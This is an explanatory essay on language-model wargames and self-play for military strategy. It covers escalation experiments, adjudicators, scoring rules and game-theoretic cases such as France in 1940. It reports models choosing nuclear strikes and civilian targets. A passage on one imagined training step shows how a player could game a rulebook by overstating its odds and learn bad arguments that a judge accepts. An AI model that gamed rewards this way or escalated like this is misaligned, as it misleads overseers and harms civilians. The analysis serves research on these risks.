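Players in the text games could write whatever they liked, but a program still checked their moves and determined the winner. A simulated crisis has no ready-made program for this, so its designers have to supply an adjudicator to decide what each move leads to, such as whether a naval blockade holds, and a scoring rule to turn the result into a reward. Experiments suggest that these choices strongly affect what the players do.

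In most of these experiments, language models play governments to test how readily they escalate. The researchers did not train the models on the results, but the records show what such training data would contain.

### Scores for escalation

Rivera and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments in 2024. According to Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, it worked as follows:

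1. Eight countries each have a history and a set of objectives, and the same language model plays all of them. The simulation starts from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.
2. On each of 14 days, every country picks actions from a list of 27, which range from peace talks to nuclear strikes.
3. A language model works out how the world has changed and describes it to the countries the next day.
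4. A fixed table gives each action an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and no clear pattern predicted when it would happen. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated most.

The scores measure how aggressive a country was, not how well it did. Elbaum and Panter point out that the set-up doesn't measure whether a country achieved its objectives. The scores work as a measurement of aggression but not as a reward for training. A developer who rewarded low scores would train a model to play a government that never resists anything. And if the scores are added up, thirty offers of peace talks would cancel out one nuclear strike.

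It is also hard to judge how much escalation is too much without knowing what people would do. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes more cautious wording from the study, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". The other experiments described here had no human players for comparison.

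### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

The players chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight are concessions, with values from −5 to −95 for complete surrender. "Return to Start Line" has a value of 0, and conventional measures run from diplomatic protests at 3 to all-out conventional war at 100. The nuclear part begins with signalling at 125, reaches a limited nuclear strike at 450 and ends with strategic nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the values. Each turn worked as follows:

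1. Each player assesses the situation and predicts the opponent's next action.
2. Each player states an intention and then picks an action, which may be different. Neither can see what the other is about to do.
3. Actions at the nuclear levels carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which pushes the action up by one to three rungs. Only the player who had the accident knows about it.
4. The player with the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. Both sides lose forces.
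5. The game ends if one side's territorial lead reaches 5 points, if a side surrenders, if both choose strategic nuclear war in the same turn, or when time runs out.

In 95% of the games, at least one player chose an action at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one reached 850, a threat against major cities. The ladder has two threats, at 850 and 950, above the value for an actual strike, so a game could count as nuclear use even if a player only threatened cities. The true share may therefore be a little below 95%. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, from 950 and 725.

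Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated 25% of the time after actions at 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25% figure to tactical nuclear use.

No player chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of their choices).

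The results changed completely when the scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out the games between copies.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 in only one of the five games without a deadline, including the one against its copy, but in all eight games with a deadline. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made the model more restrained and that the prospect of certain defeat can override this restraint, though he notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

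But the deadlines came with different stories. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". Another included a warning of the leader's execution and the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Each cell has four to eight games, so chance also plays a part.

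### What the rules paid for

Under Payne's rules, a player who concedes loses territory unless the other concedes even more, and a player who escalates further than the other gains it. The prompts also tell players that backing down will lead to a collapse of alliances or to national decline. The rules and prompts made conceding a bad move, so a player who understood the game would never do it, and no model did. Payne instead suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

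Another rule rewards nuclear use more directly. Until somebody uses a nuclear weapon, a threat against cities counts toward territory only as much as a milder threat at 350. Payne included this rule to model the idea that threats need to be credible, but it also means that a player who wants full value from its strongest threats needs somebody to use a nuclear weapon first.

The rules can't explain everything, since the three models played the same game so differently. The differences are clearest in the games each model played against a copy of itself, which are also the closest thing here to self-play. Two copies of Claude reached a decisive result in seven turns. Two copies of Gemini began nuclear signalling on the first turn and finished in nine turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, never went beyond signalling, and ended almost level. Each pair played only one game, and each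 game used a different scenario.

If GPT-5.2 had learned from its game against a copy of itself, it would have learned that restraint was safe, because the copy was just as restrained. But it lost every game without a deadline against the other two models. Similarly, KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones survived self-play because its opponent had the same blind spot.

### Games without an assigned goal

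League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see similar escalation in their own wargame and at first did not. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a long-standing border dispute, and AI players described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. League and Dawson ran three versions, a few times each:

| Version | What happened |
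|---|---|
| Both sides set their own agendas | Some nuclear demonstrations, but no war |
| Red also has new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red must resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear use |

A common explanation for escalation is that models are trained on much more text about deterrence and coercion than about how crises end peacefully. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie made this argument in an earlier essay. League and Dawson propose instead that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, though they stress that a few runs can't settle the matter. Unlike Payne's game, theirs set no goals and let players choose their moves freely, and they don't know which difference mattered.

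Both explanations are probably partly right. Payne's three models behaved differently under identical rules, which suggests that the choice of model matters, but League and Dawson's players changed their behaviour when one side received a goal, so the game seems to matter too. Running Payne's game in four versions, with or without a set goal and with or without a list of moves, would help separate these effects.

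If League and Dawson are right, their calm games are a poor guide to what self-play would produce. Reinforcement learning always gives the players a goal, which is to maximize reward. To train the players of the first version, a developer would have to decide what counts as success in a border dispute, and that would make the game more like the third version.

### Prompts, languages and models

Other experiments show how much a model's choices depend on details that have little to do with strategy. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment using a small model, Mistral-7B, with ten runs per condition. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and tried adding instructions of fewer than 50 words, such as a request to think privately about how to de-escalate.

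Touchent gave nine models a single decision in a fictional contest over a resource. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose opponent has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. Launching wins the game immediately. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each condition 30 times, in four languages, with the country losing, level or comfortably ahead.

Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes a larger test, built with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. Experts wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, and eight leading models gave about 380,000 answers.

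| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 3.33 |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 told to reason in Japanese instead of English while comfortably ahead (Touchent) | Launches fell from 93% to 37% |
| Country receiving advice: North Korea instead of the United States (Scale AI) | Choice of a nuclear option rose from 10% to 31% |
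| Sentences adding pressure towards a strike (Scale AI) | Shift of at most about 8 percentage points |
| Model giving the advice (Scale AI) | Choice of an escalatory nuclear option ranged from 8% to 23% |

Even an instruction that seems neutral can change how often a model launches. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time when given no instruction about which language to reason in, and 93% of the time when told to reason in English. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

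The models were also inconsistent, on average giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of Scale AI's escalation questions. Scale AI notes that the benchmark can't show whether the differences between countries and models are biases or reasonable responses to different situations.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, because simple instructions reduce escalation so much. But their result also means that a simulated government's behavior depends on one sentence in its prompt. Training would probably make that behavior more stable, but the model would learn whatever behavior earned the reward. In Touchent's game, a reward for winning would teach a model to launch whenever it was losing, and would give it no reason to hold back when it was winning, since it would win either way. The restraint that some models showed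 in Japanese would earn no extra reward.

### One training step

Epstein's wargame makes it possible to follow an imagined training step in detail, because it has a written rule for turning a player's text into an outcome. For each action, players state how likely they think it is to succeed and list arguments for and against. Epstein used scripted players and did not train anything. Suppose that a language model played instead and learned from the results:

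1. **Transcript.** The model proposes to blockade a port. It puts the chance of success at 60% and lists three arguments for the plan and one against.
2. **Verdict.** The rulebook turns 60% into a difficulty of 9 and adds 2 to the die roll, because the arguments in favour outnumber those against by two. The blockade works if a 20-sided die shows 7 or more, which has a probability of 70%. The die shows 10, so it works.
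3. **Reward.** The blockade helps the model's side win the game, which earns +1.
4. **Update.** As in the text games, everything the model wrote becomes more likely. This includes its choice of a blockade as well as its estimate and its arguments.

The rulebook is consistent, but a player can exploit it. If a model claims a 100% chance of success and lists three arguments in favour and none against, the difficulty is 1 and the model adds 3 to its roll. Its action then fails only when the die shows 1, so it succeeds 95% of the time. During training, the model would sometimes overstate its chances by accident and win more often when it did, so it would learn to overstate them more without learning anything about blockades.

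Using a language model as adjudicator closes this gap at least partly. When Epstein let AI judges set the difficulty themselves, the difficulty was only loosely correlated with the players' claims (−0.14 to −0.41), whereas under the rulebook the correlation is exactly −1. But a judge that weighs arguments can accept bad ones. In Piche and colleagues' coin game, a trained model told a larger one that scissors beat rock, and the larger one accepted it. A player that trains against a judge for millions of games has ample opportunity to learn which bad arguments the judge will accept.

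Inconsistent rulings would slow a model's learning, but the model would still learn what the judge usually rewards if every ruling were equally likely to depart from the judge's usual view. Epstein's AI judges contradicted themselves up to 16% of the time when ruling freely. At that rate, each ruling would have about a 9% chance of departing from the usual view, and the average difference in reward between a good action and a bad one would shrink by about a sixth.

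A consistent error does more damage. Suppose the judge has ultimatums succeed 60% of the time, but they really succeed 30% of the time. With +1 for success and −1 for failure, an ultimatum earns 0.2 on average in the simulation and would earn −0.4 in reality. If a compromise earns 0, the model learns to issue ultimatums, and further training reinforces the habit. If the judge is a copy of the player, both probably start with the same error, and nothing in the training loop could correct it. In AlphaGo Zero's training, the final score of each game corrected such errors.

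Ordinary monitoring could easily miss such errors. Epstein compared the rulebook with a panel of four judges from different developers. The panel changed the outcome of 40 of the 378 actions, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled. A developer who tracked the overall success rate would hardly notice, although the players would be rewarded for different actions. Epstein also recorded how much the judges disagreed, but this did not help identify fragile rulings.

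### Putting a number on nuclear war

Even with a perfect adjudicator, somebody has to decide what each outcome is worth. Suppose two governments each choose once, simultaneously, between holding back and launching. Following the logic of Payne's game, a government that launches alone wins and gets +1, and the other gets −1. If both hold back, both get 0. Payne's rules end the game if both launch, but a training loop needs a number, M, for that outcome.

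If the other side launches with probability p, launching earns (1 − p) + pM on average and holding back earns −p. When M is below −1, the two are equal at p = −1/M. A single policy that plays both sides will tend to settle there, because launching earns less than holding back when p is higher and more when p is lower.

| Number for mutual destruction (M) | How often each side learns to launch |
|---|---|
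| 0 | Always |
| −10 | 10% of the time |
| −100 | 1% of the time |
| −1,000 | 0.1% of the time |

With M = 0, as in a drawn game of Go, launching is better whatever the other side does. With the other values, the frequency of nuclear attack is 1/|M|, and the designer chose M. That frequency contains no information about governments, though it would come out the same in every run and might look like a discovery about deterrence. History can't supply M either, since no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear war.

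The effect of a payoff is harder to trace in real games. Wang and Soatto's *MiniHedgemony* gives a small example from a wargame, but it is a student project for a Stanford University course, so the evidence is weak. It simplifies Hedgemony, a RAND game about dividing limited defence resources, into a 20-turn contest between an attacker and a defender. Neural networks, not language models, learned the game by playing against saved versions of their opponents.

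With the game's own scoring, later versions consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto then made losses count more heavily or penalized players for taking action, hoping to produce more cautious strategies. But training became unstable, and many games ran out of time because neither side did much. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewards caution, so the changes counted it twice.

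Wang and Soatto call this passive play "degenerate", much as Payne calls GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline "pathological". Both labels fit within those games, because the restrained players did not win. But two governments that avoid damaging engagements until a crisis expires may have done what their citizens wanted. Whether restraint counts as failure or success depends on the scoring rule, which the designers wrote in both cases.

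### What the simulations can do

The simulations can still be useful. Payne values them mainly because models can play thousands of games on questions for which history offers few cases and experiments with people are too expensive. He wants researchers to calibrate the models against human behaviour first. League and Dawson want wargames to work like scientific experiments, with control groups and enough runs for statistics. They note that wargames with human players rarely meet this standard, because people are expensive and hard to standardise. They also say that any wargame pushes its players towards action more than reality does.

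Simulations can also show how a model behaves before anyone relies on its advice. Payne found that GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it faced a deadline, which is a good reason to test models under time pressure, whatever caused the change. Such tests only need to show how a model reacts, not how a war would go.

Another use is to give people ideas. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes an April 2025 game on the Snow Globe wargame system. Six people worked on a geopolitical scenario, each with an AI assistant that had a set character, such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Evidently not all six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

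Brennan and colleagues argue that a language model's tendency to make things up helps it adjudicate open-ended games, because an adjudicator has to produce outcomes that nobody planned but that still make sense. They call this "hallucination with purpose". It works when people discuss the result afterwards and can reject an implausible ruling. In a training loop, nobody is there to reject it, and the reward is calculated as if the invented outcome were a fact.

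Some parts of a crisis could still provide a sounder reward. For example, some choices can be judged under the law of war by what they target, and not only by whether they succeed. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models, all of which chose civilian targets, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. A developer could penalise such choices without knowing how the war would end. But this only rules out some moves, and Drinkall notes that military decisions rarely have a single right answer.

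Forecasts can also be scored without a judge's opinion. In Payne's game, players predicted each other's next action, and the game then showed what the other player did. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder's scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. A model could train on this reward by self-play, but it would learn to predict copies of itself. To predict people, it would need records of what people did. Snow Globe is already connected to 496 crises from the International Crisis Behavior Project. These could serve as realistic starting points, but they are less useful for testing forecasts, because a language model has probably read the outcomes of many of them.

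## Deciding what the game is

Someone had to decide who the players were, what they could do and what they wanted before any of these simulations could start. Even in League and Dawson's free-form game, the players' behaviour changed once the designers gave one side a goal. According to a long tradition in strategic thought, real opponents fight mostly over these settings. For example, a general attacks by a route that the other side left off its plans, or a politician raises an issue that splits the majority. If that is right, self-play provides practice in only the smaller part of strategy, because the players, moves and goals are fixed in advance.

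### Moves that change the game

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by giving up options. The launching game from the simulated crises can illustrate this, with its two choices renamed "stand firm" and "back down". If both sides stand firm, they destroy each other and each scores −10. A side that stands firm alone still wins 1 from the other. Self-play still leads each side to stand firm 10% of the time, for an average score of −0.1.

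Now suppose one side marches its army across a river and burns the bridge behind it while the other side watches. The army can no longer retreat, so the other side must either back down and get −1 or stand firm and get −10. If it backs down, the army's side gets +1 because it burned the bridge. With the trained policy, the other side would lose 1.9 on average, almost twice what it would lose by backing down. The policy was right for the original table, but that table didn't include the option of burning the bridge.

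Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff recommend this kind of move to companies in *The Right Game* (1995). In one example, a teacher holds 26 black cards and each of 26 students holds one red card. A dean pays $100 for every pair of a black and a red card, and the students may not bargain as a group. Each student needs the teacher as much as the teacher needs that student, so they will probably split the money evenly, and the teacher earns $1,300. But if the teacher first destroys three black cards in public, three students will end up with nothing, so the teacher can replace any student who holds out for $50 with one who accepts less. If the students settle for $10 each, the teacher earns 23 × $90 = $2,070, although the dean pays out $300 less in total.

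The political scientist William Riker found similar manoeuvres in politics and called them heresthetic, the art of arranging a choice so that one's own side wins. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he discusses a trial in the Roman Senate over the death of a consul. Some senators wanted to acquit the dead man's freedmen, some to banish them and some to execute them. Pliny the Younger, who presided, favoured acquittal. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose that 40% of the senators agreed with him, 35% wanted banishment and 25% wanted death. If the Senate voted first on guilt and then on the penalty, 60% would vote guilty and banishment would win. Pliny had the Senate vote on all three proposals at once, so that acquittal would win with 40%. But the leader of the senators who wanted death switched to banishment, and the freedmen went into exile.

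Self-play could have found the reply to Pliny's procedure, since switching votes is a legal move under it, but it would have found the procedure only if someone had included the choice of procedure in the game. The options in Riker's most famous case are even harder to list in advance. He argues that the Republicans won the American presidency in 1860 because the question of slavery in the western territories split the Democrats, who had usually held a majority on economic issues.

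### Small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, a person lists every possible state of the world and every possible act, then chooses one plan for all of them. Savage thought this made sense only in "small worlds", simplified situations in which such lists are manageable. He gave planning a picnic and playing chess as examples of tasks for which a person cannot carry out the full procedure.

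Self-play has since gone a long way towards removing chess from Savage's list. Chess was difficult because of its number of positions, but a short set of rules generates them all, and a computer can sample enough of them. A war is more like Savage's picnic, because nobody has a set of rules that generates everything that might happen in it, and more computation doesn't supply one.

Schelling famously remarked that people, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot list the things that would never occur to them. This is a good reason to play against another person, who will overlook different things, but playing against a copy doesn't help in this way because it overlooks the same things.

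A correct list of facts might not describe the game that the players are in. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), the economist Ariel Rubinstein argued that a game should model how the players perceive their situation, not its physical details. Suppose two shops will compete for exactly 100 months, and each month is a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting the other is always more profitable that month. If the owners think about the final month, they will see no reason to hold back then, so they will have no reason to hold back in month 99 either, and so on to the first month. If they simply assume that there will always be a next month, they can keep prices high for years, even though the facts are the same. Similarly, a crisis simulator could have every missile in the right place and still model the wrong game if the leaders see the situation differently.

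### The fall of France

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to model conflicts that the players see differently. A hypergame describes a conflict as a set of games, one for each player's view of it. Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea in 1979 to Germany's defeat of France in 1940. *HYPANT*, Brumley's 2003 thesis on software for analysing hypergames, gives a compact version of their analysis with each side's ranking of the outcomes.

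France believed that Germany could attack either at the Maginot Line, which fortified the Franco-German border, or further north through Belgium. France could keep its mobile troops near the line or move them north to meet an attack there. In the game France thought it was playing, the outcomes rank from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north |
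|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | France 1, Germany 4 | France 4, Germany 1 |
| France moves north | France 3, Germany 3 | France 2, Germany 2 |

This game is easy to solve. Attacking in the north is better for Germany whatever France does, so France should move north. Two copies of a program playing each other would soon settle on this pair of moves. Neither could gain by changing its move alone, so France's policy would have an exploitability of zero. Brumley reports that Bennett and Dando found no game-theoretic fault in the French plan.

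The Germans saw a third route, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, between the Maginot Line and the northern front. Their game had six outcomes:

| | Germany attacks the Maginot Line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France defends the Maginot Line | France 1, Germany 6 | France 6, Germany 2 | France 4, Germany 3 |
| France moves north | France 2, Germany 5 | France 3, Germany 4 | France 5, Germany 1 |

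The best French move in the smaller game, sending troops north, gives Germany its best outcome in the larger one. When the French moved north in spring 1940, the Germans came through the Ardennes behind them and reached the Channel coast in about ten days. The Allies had 151 divisions to Germany's 135, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, so France did not lose for lack of troops.

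More self-play in the French version of the game would only have reinforced the mistake, because the available moves did not include a German attack through the Ardennes. The copy playing Germany would never have made that attack, even in a billion games. A league of exploiters would have had the same moves, and an exploitability check would have found no flaw in the plan.

Adding the missing column changes the answer, because no pair of moves is now stable. If France moves north, Germany prefers the Ardennes. If Germany takes the Ardennes, France prefers to stay at the Maginot Line. If France stays there, Germany prefers the north. Suppose each side gets 5 points for its first-choice outcome, 4 for its second and so on down to 0. At equilibrium, France moves north only a quarter of the time and Germany goes through the Ardennes three quarters of the time. The points are arbitrary, but this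 is far from a plan in which France always moves north.

Even so, France's average rises only from 1 point to 1.5, because neither of its two moves blocks the Ardennes. France would have done better to keep a strong reserve behind the hills, but it sent the one it had, the Seventh Army, towards the Netherlands. The hypergame leaves out the option of holding that reserve back, although it was written decades later, when the outcome of the campaign was known. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, a review of the field, note that past conflicts are easier to analyse because the outcome is known. The model explains the defeat well, but it is no evidence that anyone could have written the right game in 1939.

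In 1938, General Prételat ran a staff exercise in which German forces came through the Ardennes and reached the river Meuse in about 60 hours, but the French high command did not change its plans. French planners regarded the forest as "impenetrable" and gave its approaches the lowest priority for defence, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Schelling described this habit in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints in part. He wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" and then see no need to consider it seriously.

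This weakens the claim that the trouble lies in imagination. Somebody had proposed the missing move, but the people in charge misjudged whether it would work. A simulator with accurate figures for roads, tanks and river crossings might have persuaded them. Historians also stress a misjudgement that such figures would not have corrected. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’*, a review of May's history of the campaign, he blames the defeat mainly on the Allies' misreading of German intentions, both political and military.

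### Games with unawareness

Poker programs handle hidden information well, and in the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed how to treat uncertainty about an opponent's options and preferences as hidden information too. Each player assigns a probability to every possible version of them and chooses the action that does best on average. According to Brumley, Bennett objected that people in real conflicts don't reason this way. A deeper problem is that players can't assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of. Poker players can assign one to every hand the opponent might hold because they know the deck, but a player who never considered an attack through the Ardennes can't do the same for it.

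The usual mathematical model of knowledge cannot even describe someone who has overlooked a possibility. In that model, a person considers some set of situations possible and knows a statement if it is true in all of them. Suppose a general doesn't know that the Ardennes are safe:

1. At least one situation he considers possible is one in which the Ardennes are not safe.
2. In each situation he considers possible, he would consider the same set possible, including that one.
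3. So in all of them, he doesn't know that the Ardennes are safe. He therefore knows that he doesn't know it.

Anyone who lacks an answer is thus aware of the question. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved a more general version of this result in 1998, which prompted economists and computer scientists to build games with unawareness.

In the version by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, the modeller writes down several games, some more detailed than others. Each time a player has to move, a function specifies which game the player believes is being played, and the player chooses the best strategy within that game. For 1940, the function assigns the French the table with two columns and the Germans the one with three, so France moves north and Germany comes through the Ardennes. If a player suspects that something is missing from the game, Halpern and Rêgo represent it with a "virtual" move that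 the player cannot describe. The French could then have prepared for "something else", but they would still have had to guess how bad it would be.

Hypergames do much the same with levels. At the first level, players see different games and no one realises it. At the second, at least one player knows that they see different games, as Germany did in 1940. The players may be wrong about each other's options, preferences or even who is taking part, and an enemy can encourage such errors. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies let the Germans learn that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais region. Brumley models this as a third-level hypergame, in which both sides have listed the right moves but Germany is wrong about which one the Allies prefer. Trencsenyi (2025) extends the point to artificial agents, which also rarely understand their situation in exactly the same way.

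Repeated play can correct a player's wrong view of the game. Kovach and colleagues describe work by Gharesifard and Cortés on players who meet many times, see the results and sometimes try a move just to learn from it. Under suitable conditions, their misperceptions shrink. A poker program that plays humans every day can find the bets missing from its model this way, but France had no second round in which to use what it had learned.

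All these models are tools for an analyst who can see more than the players do. The analyst can use them to work out the consequences of an oversight that someone has already identified, but they include no method for finding one.

### Two contests that the rules decided

EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program, is often cited as a machine that beat people by approaching a game differently. In 1981, Lenat entered it in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each contestant designs a fleet within a budget of a trillion credits. EURISKO prepared by simulating battles between fleet designs, a method closely related to self-play. Most contestants brought well-protected, manoeuvrable ships, but EURISKO won with a fleet of mostly small, slow ships with many weapons.

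The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to favour agile fleets. EURISKO won again, in part because its fleet destroyed its own damaged ships, which raised the agility of the rest. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

EURISKO won with moves the Traveller rules already allowed, which its opponents missed because of their ideas of what a navy looks like. Self-play can be very good at finding such moves, as box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment also showed. But the fleets won because of how the rules scored a battle, so their success is not evidence about real navies. The organisers, meanwhile, were playing a different game, in which they could change the rules or cancel the event, and only Lenat could respond to that.

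Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, shows that the people running a contest may change its rules if they dislike the result. The exercise cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle instead of radio and struck first with missiles and swarms of small boats. In the computer simulation, his attack sank 16 American warships. The organisers refloated the fleet, restricted what Van Riper could do, and continued the exercise. He gave up his command partway through and later complained that the exercise had become scripted.

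The organisers replied, reasonably for a training event, that thousands of real troops had come to train on a fixed schedule, so the exercise could not end in its first days. Some critics have also doubted whether such small boats could have carried out the simulated attack. A system trained on the first result would learn that swarms of boats destroy fleets, while one trained on the restart would learn that a fleet can safely gather near a hostile coast. The umpires' decision determined which lesson the system would learn, and neither version of the exercise could show which was true.

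### Putting the reframing into the game

A defender of self-play can reply that every example here becomes an ordinary game once the new move is added to the list of allowed moves. If players can burn the bridge before choosing whether to stand firm or back down, a program will discover commitment by itself. If senators first choose a voting procedure, a program can learn to choose the one that suits it. Nothing in the mathematics prevents a designer from adding such moves, and large language models reduce the labour because players can describe any move in words.

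The same difficulty recurs with the larger game, because somebody must write that too. Nomic, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, is an example. Players take turns proposing changes to the rules, including the rules on how to change them. But the game needs an initial set of rules, and when players disagree about what a rule means, one of them acts as judge. A self-play version would therefore need an adjudicator, with the problems that adjudicators had in the simulated crises. Systems that generate new environments for their agents have a similar limit, because a person defined the space of possible environments.

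The larger game, however, only has to contain more than the opponent has thought of, not everything. A language model trained on a great deal of military history would surely suggest an attack through the Ardennes. When players used Snow Globe to brainstorm, AI assistants gave them ideas they had not considered, which suggests that this already works to some extent.

Judging what a move would achieve is probably harder than getting it onto the list. Whether tanks can cross the Ardennes in three days depends on roads and fuel, which engineers can measure and a simulator can include. Whether the students will accept $10 depends on how angry they are with the teacher, and whether slavery will split the Democrats depends on what millions of voters come to care about. Self-play seems likely to help with reframings that depend on physical facts, provided somebody checks the physics. For reframings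 that work by changing what people want, self-play needs a model of people who can change in ways the model's data may not include.

### Learning rules that nobody has explained

Machines also no longer need to be told the rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games by planning in a model that it has learned. It consists of three connected functions:

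1. The first turns what the program has seen so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the final result.

To choose a move, MuZero searches ahead as AlphaGo Zero does, but it uses the second function in place of the rules. Training adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards, results and moves match those from actual play and search. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for these predictions, so it need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which is given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go.

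MuZero therefore removes one condition self-play seemed to need, an exact simulator for looking ahead. It still has to practise in a real game, where software applies the true rules, identifies the legal moves in the current position, and determines who won. Training it the same way for war would require fighting many real wars.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to the problem of an unknown game. It places an AI system in small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions. The system has to act to find out what its controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of these worlds. At release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September 2026, the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the test in the same way. The same model scored 99.9%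 with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

AI systems can now work out an unexplained game, which people could still dispute in early 2026. This also matters for strategy, because a large part of a diplomat's job is finding out what the other side is trying to do. But in each of these worlds, a designer fixed the hidden rules and the goal before the test began. The rules stay the same while the player investigates, a wrong guess wastes a few moves, and the software confirms when the player has won. The player never has to decide what the game should be or stop an opponent from changing it.

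In the autumn of 1939, the German plan put the main attack in the north, as the French expected. A system that inferred hidden intentions perfectly would have confirmed this expectation. The German command moved the main attack to the Ardennes in February 1940, partly because a copy of the old plan had fallen into Allied hands. The French could not have discovered the new plan before then because the Germans had not yet adopted it.

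## Does skill learned in simulated contests carry over to real ones?

The best evidence that skill learned in simulated contests can carry over to real ones comes from fighter aircraft. Since 2023, AI agents that learned to dogfight in simulators have flown real jets against human pilots and, by one official's account, fought them about evenly. The evidence is weaker for contests that depend less on physics and more on human behavior.

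### Dogfights in a simulator

In a dogfight, pilots fight at close range, each trying to get behind the other or at least point the gun first. In August 2020, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of a competition in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s in dogfights. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams took part, and the winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Banger also flew in simulation, wearing a virtual reality headset.

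Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the runner-up, which Lockheed Martin built, and the rules of the simulation:

1. A software model of the F-16 calculates how the aircraft responds to its controls, 50 times a second.
2. Each agent receives the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor error.
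3. An agent damages its opponent whenever the opponent is inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. The damage per second is (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d is the distance in feet.
4. An aircraft loses if its health reaches zero or it drops below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight is a draw.

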